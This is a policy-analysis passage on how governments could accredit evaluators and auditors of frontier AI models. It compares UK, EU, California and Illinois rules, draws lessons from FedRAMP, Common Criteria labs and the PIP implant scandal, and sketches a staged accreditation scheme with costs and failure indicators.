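Suppose the hacking laboratory gains UKAS accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. It then starts a compliance auditing business and gains separate UKAS accreditation for that work under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The table shows how far each place would recognise the two accreditations.

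| | Accredited hacking tests | Accredited compliance audits | Separate approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Count with any customer that asks for accreditation | The same | None that the law yet requires for either job |
| EU | European accreditors should treat the reports as technically equivalent | The same | The Commission must appoint anyone who tests models on its behalf |
| California | Probably allowed without registration; good evidence in an application to become an IVO | Accreditation does not replace registration | Registration from 1 January 2029 for covered audits; IVO designation is optional |
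| Illinois | Do not satisfy the audit duty | Evidence of "demonstrated competence" | None, because no office approves auditors |

In Britain, UKAS accreditation is mainly a commercial advantage. It might help an evaluator persuade a developer's insurers or a government buyer, if they knew to check what it covers.

UKAS belongs to both the European and global accreditors' arrangements. European Accreditation calls its arrangement a "passport to trade" that removes the need for repeated testing. The arrangement applies to accreditors and the customers who trust them, but it gives a UKAS-accredited laboratory no status under the AI Act. If the Commission considered appointing the laboratory to test a model, UKAS's files could help it check the laboratory's expertise and independence, but the Commission would still have to make its own decision. The files also wouldn't make the laboratory a notified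 body, which is an organisation that an EU country appoints to check certain high-risk products.

Compliance auditors at a London laboratory accredited by UKAS would still have to register in California, because the registration rule in CalMatters' digest of AB 1405 makes no exception for foreign auditors or UKAS accreditation. The laboratory's hacking testers probably would not have to register, but it would still have to meet California's own criteria to become an independent verification organisation (IVO).

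Illinois would be an easy but uncertain market to enter. The audit section of the Act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, doesn't require an American auditor, so a developer could hire the London firm directly. The firm's inspection accreditation would be better evidence of competence than its hacking accreditation, because the audit concerns compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few candidates will have both audit experience and AI safety expertise. The London firm would therefore have an unusual advantage.

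An audit under a future British law would not by itself satisfy the Illinois Act, because Illinois can accept designated federal rules in place of its own but not British ones. An auditor could still use much of the same evidence for two reports, examining the release records once and then judging them separately against each law. Latham & Watkins point out that the Illinois and California thresholds for large developers are materially identical, and both states require a published safety framework.

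### The case against a Californian scheme

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, thinks California has made this problem worse. On 14 August, BSA (2026) criticised SB 813 and AB 1405 for creating a state auditing regime while international standards were still being developed. It called on California to build on the international work instead of adding "fragmentation". Amendments on 24 August removed the planned AI commission, but BSA still opposed the amended bill.

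The next day, BSA objected more specifically in its letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), that SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to hold accreditation under a recognised system, have a record of comparable work or show that anyone has independently validated its methods. The state must align its criteria with existing standards only "to the extent practicable", so those criteria could diverge from other countries'. BSA also warned that the state's designation could lend credibility to evaluators of very uneven quality.

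BSA has a point about duplicated accreditation. A London firm that had already passed a UKAS assessment might have to prove the same things again in California. The fees would be a smaller waste than the assessors' time. If each of the four jurisdictions spent 36 assessor-days a year on each of a dozen evaluators, they would use 1,728 days in total, compared with 432 if they shared one assessment of each evaluator. There may not be enough qualified assessors to do 1,728 days of work a year.

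But BSA says that AI auditing methods are too immature for a state designation, while recommending established accreditation processes that would have to judge the same methods. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products an IVO might assess, and in its letter BSA prefers impact assessments and risk management by companies themselves to outside audits. Adopting international accreditation would address BSA's complaint about fragmentation but might not win its support for audits.

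The enacted text of SB 813 partly addresses this problem. It requires the agency to try to avoid duplication, including by accepting reports, assessments and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they also meet California's. BSA's letter does not discuss this clause. LegiScan records further amendments on 26 August, the day after BSA wrote.

The clause may help evaluators more than developers, because it applies to the section of the law on how an evaluator becomes an IVO. Its most natural use would be to let the London firm submit UKAS's assessment report with its application. But the phrase "to the extent practicable" gives the agency a good deal of discretion, and an evaluator won't know what it will accept until the criteria appear.

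The agency could remove much of the duplication by writing Global ACI's model clause into those criteria. Accreditation from any signatory, for the relevant standard and scope, would then count as evidence of technical competence, and the agency's staff could concentrate on checking evaluators for conflicts of interest and knowledge of Californian law. The agency should keep a direct route for evaluators without accreditation, because some of the best might otherwise be unable to apply.

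## Dividing the work and introducing it in stages

California could accept a London evaluator's UKAS accreditation as evidence of competence and check for conflicts of interest itself. A country can similarly divide the work among its own institutions, because each of the three kinds of accreditor is strong where another is weak.

| Test | National accreditation body | AI safety institute | Purpose-built body |
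|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Weak at first: few AI testers of its own | Strong: its staff build and run model tests | Unproven: it starts with nobody |
| Independence | Fair: no single customer matters much, but its fees come from the firms it judges | Weak: ministers can redirect it, and it may be judging rivals | Good with a compulsory levy, poor if developers can opt out |
| Legitimacy | Fair: an established role, but usually no power to bar anyone from working | Fair: government backing, often without a statute | Strong with a good statute; otherwise it relies on customers' trust |
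| International recognition | Strong: accreditors already have agreements | Weak: institutes run joint tests but don't promise to accept results | None at first |
| Ability to keep pace | Fair: flexible scopes make up for some slow procedures | Strong while developers give it new models | Good once running, but slow to start |

The ratings for institutes assume one as well funded as the UK's AISI. CAISI would score lower on expertise and pace.

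Dividing the work lets a government draw on the strengths of each option, but mistakes can occur whenever one body hands work to another. American and European regulators have divided similar work for years, and a government designing such a system can learn at least as much from their failures as from their rules.

### Cloud-security assessors under FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for US government agencies. A cloud company hires an outside assessor to test its service, and the assessor needs two approvals before its report counts. First, A2LA, a private accreditor, checks the competence of the assessor's staff and the assessor's compliance with the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020. FedRAMP tells assessors to expect this stage to take at least a year. FedRAMP then reviews A2LA's recommendation and makes its own decision.

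A2LA and FedRAMP continue to divide the work after approval, under rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June. A2LA checks each assessor every year and fully reassesses it every two years. An assessor that takes more than 75 days to correct a fault gets a public "in remediation" label, which warns customers without putting the assessor out of business. FedRAMP immediately removes any assessor whose accreditation lapses. An assessor that loses FedRAMP's approval twice can never regain it.

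These checks did not prevent a serious failure involving GCC High, a group of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP began asking in 2020 for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors Microsoft had hired and paid, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

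FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High in October 2023 after 480 hours of staff time, then restarted it the following year under a new director. The new team finished reviewing only two of the many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway in December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions attached to the approval.

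The Justice Department reviewed the product itself and adopted it in 2020, before FedRAMP had finished its review. At a 2023 meeting, Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessor's and the department's findings. He later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP didn't trust an assessor it had approved, it should take that up with the assessor. That was reasonable, and FedRAMP did put Kratos on a corrective action plan. But approving an assessor doesn't make every report it writes correct, so the specialist authority still needs the power and the staff to reject one. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million.

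An AI scheme could avoid part of this problem by giving an evaluation no legal effect until the responsible body accepts it. It should also require evaluators to state in the report what evidence was missing, where the public or at least the regulator can see it, instead of mentioning it privately.

### Common Criteria laboratories

In the United States, two public bodies divide the work of approving laboratories that test security products under the Common Criteria. NVLAP, the government accreditor, assesses the laboratory as an organisation, and the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), run by the National Security Agency, supervises its technical work. Nine laboratories were approved in 2025, so the market is almost as small as the one for frontier evaluators.

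*NVLAP Common Criteria Testing* (Leaman, 2014) describes how a laboratory becomes accredited. NVLAP reads the laboratory's procedures and visits for about two days. Once the laboratory has corrected any faults, it finds a paying customer and evaluates a real product under NIAP's supervision as its proficiency test. NIAP reports the outcome to NVLAP, which decides whether to accredit the laboratory, and NIAP certifies the product. The laboratory and its parent company may not advise the customer on that product. NIAP warns the customer that the laboratory might fail and suggests making sure another laboratory could take over the results.

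Laboratories must keep demonstrating their competence after they are approved. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013, last updated 2025) requires one supervised evaluation a year. NIAP assigns penalty points for problems it finds in a laboratory's work, and the laboratory must stay below 12 points over two years.

A supervised job would be a good test of AI evaluators because it shows how they cope with a real developer, a deadline and incomplete access. But the supervisor can't tell whether the evaluator missed any faults, so an accreditor would still need trials with planted ones.

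The Common Criteria scheme had its own failure in February 2024, when NIAP certified two Ivanti network security products. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) found that NIAP officials did not know Ivanti had disclosed a fifth serious vulnerability 15 days before the certification. NIAP's procedures did not require them to search for new vulnerabilities after the laboratory's last search.

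The laboratory hadn't tested the main feature of one product either. Ivanti sold it as a virtual private network, which lets staff connect securely from outside the office, but chose to have it tested against the requirements for general network devices. The DoD Office of Inspector General told NIAP about the vulnerabilities in May 2024, yet both products were still on the approved list in July 2025. NIAP later removed those versions but left newer ones on the list.

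Better accreditation of the laboratory would not have fixed this, because NIAP's rules let the customer help choose the test. Similarly, an AI developer could hire a laboratory accredited to test for hacking ability when its model's greatest danger is biological. Whoever accepts AI evaluations should therefore decide which tests a model needs, and search for new evidence on the day it accepts the report.

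### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

General accreditors have a smaller role in approving the EU's notified bodies, which check products such as medical devices before sale, than in the American schemes. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an applicant may submit a national accreditation body's certificate as evidence about its organisation and quality management. The authorities must consider the certificate but still carry out their own assessment.

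National regulators, the European Commission and a group representing the member states set up a joint team to assess each applicant, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*. Involving other countries makes it harder for one government to approve a weak local firm. MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) explains that the authorities fully reassess a notified body three years after its appointment and every four years after that.

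The process is thorough but slow. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), which covers 41 notified bodies, found that a new certificate for an ordinary medical device took 13 months or more in about 70% of cases. An AI developer could release several models in that time.

The best-known failure happened under earlier, looser rules. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved gel. FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants before the implants left the market in 2010. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified that they met safety rules. It maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*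 (2015).

TÜV could have found the fraud without opening an implant. In February 2021, a French appeals court ruled that TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and ordered TÜV to pay damages to more than 13,000 women (DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021)).

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was responsible. A lower court held it liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. France's highest court revived the case in 2018, reasoning that TÜV had said it checked PIP's raw-material records and so should have investigated further (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, 2019). Three months after the 2021 ruling against TÜV, another appeals court rejected many plaintiffs' claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).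 Prescrire reports that the highest court confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV had failed in its duties.

An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's computing bills with the training runs it has declared, since a large gap might mean an undisclosed model. It could also use a digital fingerprint to check that the released checkpoint is the one the evaluator tested. An accreditor should include such checks in a compliance auditor's scope to avoid later court disputes over who was responsible for them.

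### Stein and colleagues' three steps

Regulators in different industries divide this work in very different ways. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, medical software, company accounts and nuclear cybersecurity, to decide who should evaluate advanced AI. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the risks are severe or poorly understood, the claims are expensive to verify, or the auditor must see sensitive information.
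2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large volume of routine work favours private firms.
3. Choose the auditor that fits. Critical work goes to a public body or to experts it appoints, and routine work can go to firms the company selects.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could do governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box tests under public oversight. A government that followed this advice would have fewer private evaluators to accredit, but someone would still need to check the government's own testers.

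The nine cases show how governments have divided the work but not which divisions worked best, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they use the number of Google News results to estimate how much the public cares about an industry's risks.

Their conclusions also concern who should evaluate. They call for schemes to accredit private auditors but don't settle who should run those schemes. The first two steps can still help if we apply them to each of the accreditor's tasks. Checking who owns an evaluator involves familiar methods and few secrets, so a general accreditor can do it. Judging whether a biology test would catch a dangerous model involves uncertain methods and possibly secret information, so a safety institute may be better suited to it. The method doesn't help with disciplining evaluators, because the main analysis leaves out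 enforcement.

Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a country like the United States may need hundreds of staff for AI auditing. Most of those staff would evaluate models, so an accreditor would need far fewer. For radio devices, which private laboratories test, Stein and colleagues count about seven people at the Federal Communications Commission and one at NVLAP. Their figure for accounting is less useful here because it counts two SEC employees who deal with the PCAOB but leaves out the PCAOB's own inspectors.

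### Three developers and five evaluators

Suppose a country has three frontier developers and five evaluators. Evaluators A and B test hacking ability, C tests biological capability, and D and E audit compliance. The country already has a national accreditation body and a safety institute. Its parliament creates a small licensing office inside an existing regulator and gives the scheme a legal right to observe evaluations.

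| Task | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality checks | National accreditation body | Reads contracts, ownership records and funding, and visits every evaluator |
| Technical trials | Safety institute | Gives A, B and C models with known properties, and gives D and E mock company records with approvals missing |
| Security clearance | The government's vetting service, at the office's request | Clears C's biologists and anyone else who will see secret threat information |
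| Approval and discipline | Licensing office | Reads both bodies' reports and signs each approval, refusal or suspension |
| Appeals | Three people from outside all these bodies, one of them cleared | Reconsider the decision; the evaluator can then go to court |

Suppose A does very well in its trial, but the accreditation body finds that one developer supplied 40% of A's computing. The office could approve A to test only the other two developers' models. If B has excellent records but fails its trial, the office should refuse it, since good paperwork can't make up for failing to detect a dangerous ability.

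If A had recently contradicted one of the institute's own findings, a foreign institute could mark A's trial instead. If a person is refused a security clearance, that should limit what they may see but not count against the evaluator's competence.

The accreditation body would spend 36 days on each evaluator's first assessment, or 180 days in total. Two later rounds of visits at 12 days each would add 120. At $2,000 a day, these 300 days would cost $600,000 over three years. The other costs assume $300,000 a year for each full-time employee:

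- three people at the institute: $2.7 million
- four people at the licensing office: $3.6 million
- computing, secure premises, clearances and appeals, at $500,000 a year: $1.5 million

The total is $8.4 million, or $2.8 million a year. A levy would cost each of the three developers about $930,000 a year, whereas fees would cost each of the five evaluators $560,000.

The institute's three employees would have about 660 working days a year between them. They could spend 360 building trials, 150 observing and marking evaluators, and 150 testing models themselves to keep their skills current. If one resigned, the scheme might lose its only biology examiner, so the institute should train a substitute from the start.

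### From provisional approval to full accreditation in 36 months

| Months | What happens | What an evaluator may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The office publishes provisional criteria, takes comments and sets them to expire in month 30 | Work as before |
| 4–6 | The office checks conflicts, contracts and staff; the institute checks computer security | Do one stated kind of work with provisional approval, and label its reports "provisional" |
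| 7–12 | The accreditation body makes its first assessments; the institute runs a practice trial | Continue, if it corrects serious faults |
| 13–24 | Each evaluator does a real job with an observer from the institute and takes a trial that counts | Continue, unless the office suspends it |
| 25–30 | The office decides on full accreditation and replaces the provisional criteria; appeals begin | Work with full accreditation, or stop the refused work once any appeal fails |
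| 31–36 | The accreditation body finishes its second round of visits; outsiders review a sample of decisions | Do legally required work only with full accreditation |

The practice trial doesn't count because the institute needs to find out whether the trial itself is fair. If all three laboratories miss the same fault, the fault may be too hard to find or the access too limited. The supervised stage lasts a year because compliance audits are annual, and a shorter stage might leave D or E with no job to observe.

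The timetable assumes that the law is already in force, that the office can borrow its four staff from the regulator, and that the institute can spare three testers immediately. Hiring new people instead could easily add six months. The timetable also assumes that no appeal reaches a court before month 36. If one does, the office should be able to extend the evaluator's provisional approval unless there is a safety or security reason not to.

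Provisional approval can easily become permanent, because developers and evaluators will get used to it and nobody will want to interrupt an audit. The law should therefore end it in month 36, except for published extensions for pending appeals. If C failed and the country had no other biology evaluator, the office could accept one with suitable foreign accreditation or ask the institute to do the work temporarily. Either would be better than lowering the standard to keep C in business.

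### Signs that the design is failing

If the office approves all five applicants, that might only mean that the applicants were good. If each has an independent 80% chance of deserving approval, all five will deserve it about 33% of the time. For 20 separate scope entries, the same calculation gives about 1%, so approving all 20 would be a much stronger warning that the office may be too lenient.

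Counting refusals can also make an accreditor look more rigorous than it is. European notified bodies had refused 650 of 28,489 device applications by February 2025, but 39% of the refusals were for incomplete applications and 26% were for work outside the body's scope (GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*). An AI office could have many refusals like these and still never turn away an incompetent evaluator. To correct for this, outside experts should reassess a sample of files without seeing the original decision, and the office should slip an invented file with a serious technical fault into the applications its staff review. If they approve it, the office needs better assessors or stricter criteria.

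Approvals can also fall behind model releases. For each new frontier model, the office should record whether an approved evaluator had a suitable, current method on the day of release. If none did for two releases in a row, the office could move staff from routine visits to new methods and give provisional approval to small changes within 30 days. It should not approve an evaluator merely because the queue is long.

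The specialist body is the most likely bottleneck. In March 2026, NVLAP stopped accepting applications from cryptographic testing laboratories because its specialist partner didn't have enough staff to help assess them (NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026)). The pause covered applications received since 1 January 2025, so some laboratories may have waited 14 months to learn that NVLAP wouldn't assess them. An AI accreditor should publish its waiting times, and its budget should rise with the number of applications.

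It is harder to notice when two bodies rely on each other's checks. In the example, the accreditation body might assume the institute had examined the grading software, while the institute assumed the laboratory assessment covered it. If each body independently catches 70% of serious faults, together they catch 91%. If one accepts the other's answer, they catch only 70%, and if neither looks, they catch none.

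To correct this, each body should name the person who examined each item and the evidence that person saw. The office should return any file in which an essential item has no name beside it. Both bodies should also separately examine a few of the most important items, such as whether the tested checkpoint matches the released one, and then compare their answers.

Finally, one evaluator may end up doing nearly all the work. Work is spread unevenly among notified bodies. The 41 in Team-NB's survey had issued 17,260 certificates, an average of about 420 each, but half had issued 68 or fewer. If one AI evaluator wrote most of the country's reports, the office might hesitate to suspend it, much as FedRAMP felt unable to refuse a product that agencies already used.

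If one evaluator does more than half of the work in a field for a year, the office should find out why. Neutral assignment, as in the proposed clearinghouse, would help if developers are choosing that evaluator because it is lenient. If it is the only good one, the levy could pay to train staff at a second. FedRAMP requires assessors to complete at least two assessments every two years to keep their status, but in a field with so few jobs, that rule could push out the remaining competitors. An AI scheme should let a small evaluator stay accredited by passing extra trials until it wins more work.
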